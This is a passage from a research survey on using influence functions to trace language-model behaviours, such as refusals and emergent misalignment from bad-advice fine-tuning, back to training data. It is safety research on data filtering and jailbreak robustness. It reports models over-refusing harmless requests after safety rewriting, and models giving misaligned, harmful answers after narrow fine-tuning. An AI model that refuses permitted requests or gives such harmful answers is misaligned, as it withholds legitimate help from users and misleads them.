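In OLMo2-1B, rewriting the examples chosen with EK-FAC, which accounts for curvature, had a larger lasting effect than rewriting those chosen by a plain dot product of gradients.

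The pattern was similar for refusals of harmful requests in OLMo2-7B. Turning the examples predicted to help into refusals raised the model's score on harmful jailbreak prompts from 79.2% to 88.0%, while rewriting random examples gave 79.5%. Deleting either the examples predicted to help or those predicted to hurt gave 78.4%. The safer model also refused many more harmless requests, which lowered its score on XSTest, a test for such refusals, from 51.6% to 25.2%.

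### Tracing misalignment to its data

Fine-tuning a model on bad material from a narrow domain, such as wrong career advice, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used influence scores to estimate which examples contribute most to this effect. They checked the estimates by removing sets of data and retraining 12 times for each set.

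After training on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random 20% of the examples hardly changed that rate. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. WildGuard, a classifier that scores how harmful a text is, was a poorer guide to which examples to remove.

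This is good evidence for a modest claim about intervention. The top-ranked examples contributed to the misalignment, but most of it remained without them, and training on the low-ranked examples alone still produced a misaligned model. EK-FAC was only slightly better than gradient similarity without curvature.

Rosser and Lee (2026) got weaker results in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, used several methods to choose which half of the data to remove, and retrained on the rest.

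| How they chose the 6,000 examples | Share of the bad advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Similar changes in the model's activity | 68% | 6.1% |
| A classifier trained on the model's activity | 76% | 2.7% |
| A language model that read each example | 97% | 0% |

With 800 answers per model, the gap between EK-FAC and random removal is about the size of the sampling error. EK-FAC removed slightly more bad advice than the method based on changes in activity, but left twice as much misalignment. The number of bad examples a method finds is therefore not a reliable guide to the effect of removing them.

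The two studies' results may differ because they used influence functions to measure different things. Paulo and colleagues compared aligned and misaligned answers to the same prompts, which cancels out features the answers share, such as giving advice. Sindlinger and colleagues likewise found that some grammatical patterns showed up only in a comparison. The data also differed, since every example in the career-advice experiment was bad.

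Rosser and Lee then tried seven ordinary behaviours of a fine-tuned model, including bold formatting and telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the top-ranked 10% or 25% of examples rarely worked better than removing random ones, whichever ranking method they used. Refusal was the main exception. Most of the behaviours also appeared after training only on coding problems. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned them in earlier training, and that almost any training as an assistant brings them out. If so, ranking the fine-tuning examples can't identify the text that taught the behaviours, because that text isn't among them.

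Influence scores may be most useful when harmful data looks harmless. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a dataset for teaching models to follow instructions. They removed the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers. In models trained on the rest, GCG, an automated search for prompts that get past refusals, succeeded up to 22% less often. The filter also did better than a language model that read and judged the examples.

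They left out curvature, arguing that they needed only a ranking. That argument doesn't hold in general, because curvature can change the order of the scores and even their signs, as in the two-weight example. The retraining results show that the simpler ranking was still useful here. In one setting of *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, removing the 30 examples ranked highest by another method without curvature improved safety more than removing those that WildGuard chose.

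### The effects of examples don't simply add up

Most of these methods score examples one at a time, but the researchers then remove many at once. Adding up the scores assumes that the examples have independent effects, much as a diagonal approximation assumes that weights do. Even with an exact Hessian, adding the scores still treats the examples as independent.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, derive one of the missing terms. Write uᵢ = H⁻¹tᵢ for the direction in which removing example i shifts the weights. Removing a group shifts them by about d = (1/N) Σ uᵢ. Suppose a behaviour f, such as the loss on a test question, has gradient q and Hessian H_f. To second order, it changes by

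q·d + ½ dᵀH_f d = (1/N) Σ qᵀuᵢ + (1/2N²) Σ uᵢᵀH_f uⱼ

where the last sum runs over all pairs in the group, including each example paired with itself. The first sum is the usual total of the influence scores. The terms for different examples in the last sum are the interactions.

For example, let the test loss be ½(w − 3)² with w at 0, and suppose removing either of two similar examples raises w by 1 and removing both raises it by 2. Removing one lowers the loss from 4.5 to 2, a drop of 2.5. Removing both lowers it to 0.5, a drop of 4, which is less than the 5 you get by adding the two separate drops. Adding the usual influence scores gives a drop of 6, while the second-order formula gives exactly 4. When the behaviour's curvature is positive and the examples push the weights in similar directions, adding up the scores overstates the benefit of removing bad examples and understates the harm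 of removing good ones.

Heo and colleagues retrained models without groups of similar examples, which are a hard case for additive scores. Including it made the predictions more accurate on all six combinations of model and dataset, and their rank correlation with the retraining results rose by as much as 0.67.

They also used the scores to choose 5% of about 270,000 examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, separately for each of seven tasks. Choosing by the sum of the influence scores gave an average result of 57.3, worse than the 63.0 from choosing at random. Including interactions between examples raised the average to 66.9. The two influence methods were otherwise the same, so this gain comes from accounting for overlap between examples.

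The formula still leaves out another effect, because it assumes that the weight shifts themselves add up. Suppose two identical examples each pull a weight toward 1, while a weak penalty pulls it toward 0:

½(w − 1)² + ½(w − 1)² + 0.05w²

Training gives w = 0.952. Removing one example lowers w only to 0.909, because the other example provides the same information, but removing both lowers it to 0. The influence function predicts 0.907 for removing both, so its estimate of the shift is 21 times too small. The new term can't correct this error because it uses the same estimate.

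In 2020, Basu, You and Feizi proposed a correction for the shift. When Heo and colleagues added it to their own formula, it either made little difference or made the predictions much worse.

Redundant examples may also explain why filtering had so little effect on emergent misalignment. Paulo and colleagues found that training on a random 5% of the bad advice produced slightly more misalignment than training on the full dataset. If so few examples can teach the behaviour, the 80% left after filtering can easily make up for the 20% removed.

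### Is curvature the main problem?

Some researchers think that better curvature estimates would not solve the larger problems. *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) attributes much of the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining to unconverged training and damping. Damping replaces H with H + λI, so the formula gives the shift that would result if training also included a penalty of ½λ times the squared distance from the current weights. Retraining from scratch has no such penalty, so even a perfect calculation with damping can give the wrong prediction.

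Another obstacle is that the outcome of training varies between runs, because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec and Reid, 2025) proposes asking how removing examples would change the distribution of outcomes, instead of the outcome of a single run.

Both objections limit what an influence score can mean, but curvature still matters, since ASTRA predicted the results of retraining better than EK-FAC when both used the same damping. The evidence from language models is more mixed. EK-FAC clearly helped Luo and colleagues choose examples to rewrite but was only slightly better than gradient similarity at choosing bad advice to remove.

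For choosing or removing groups of examples, redundancy among the examples currently looks like a bigger problem than the approximation of the training loss's curvature. In the Llama experiment, a selection method that had done worse than random became the best on average after it accounted for redundancy, with the same curvature estimate. No experiment has compared curvature approximations as directly for that task.

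Random variation also limits which causal claims are justified. Paulo and colleagues' results support the claim that removing 1,180 particular examples lowered the average rate of misaligned answers from about 45% to 40% over 12 training runs, but not that any one of those examples caused a particular harmful answer.
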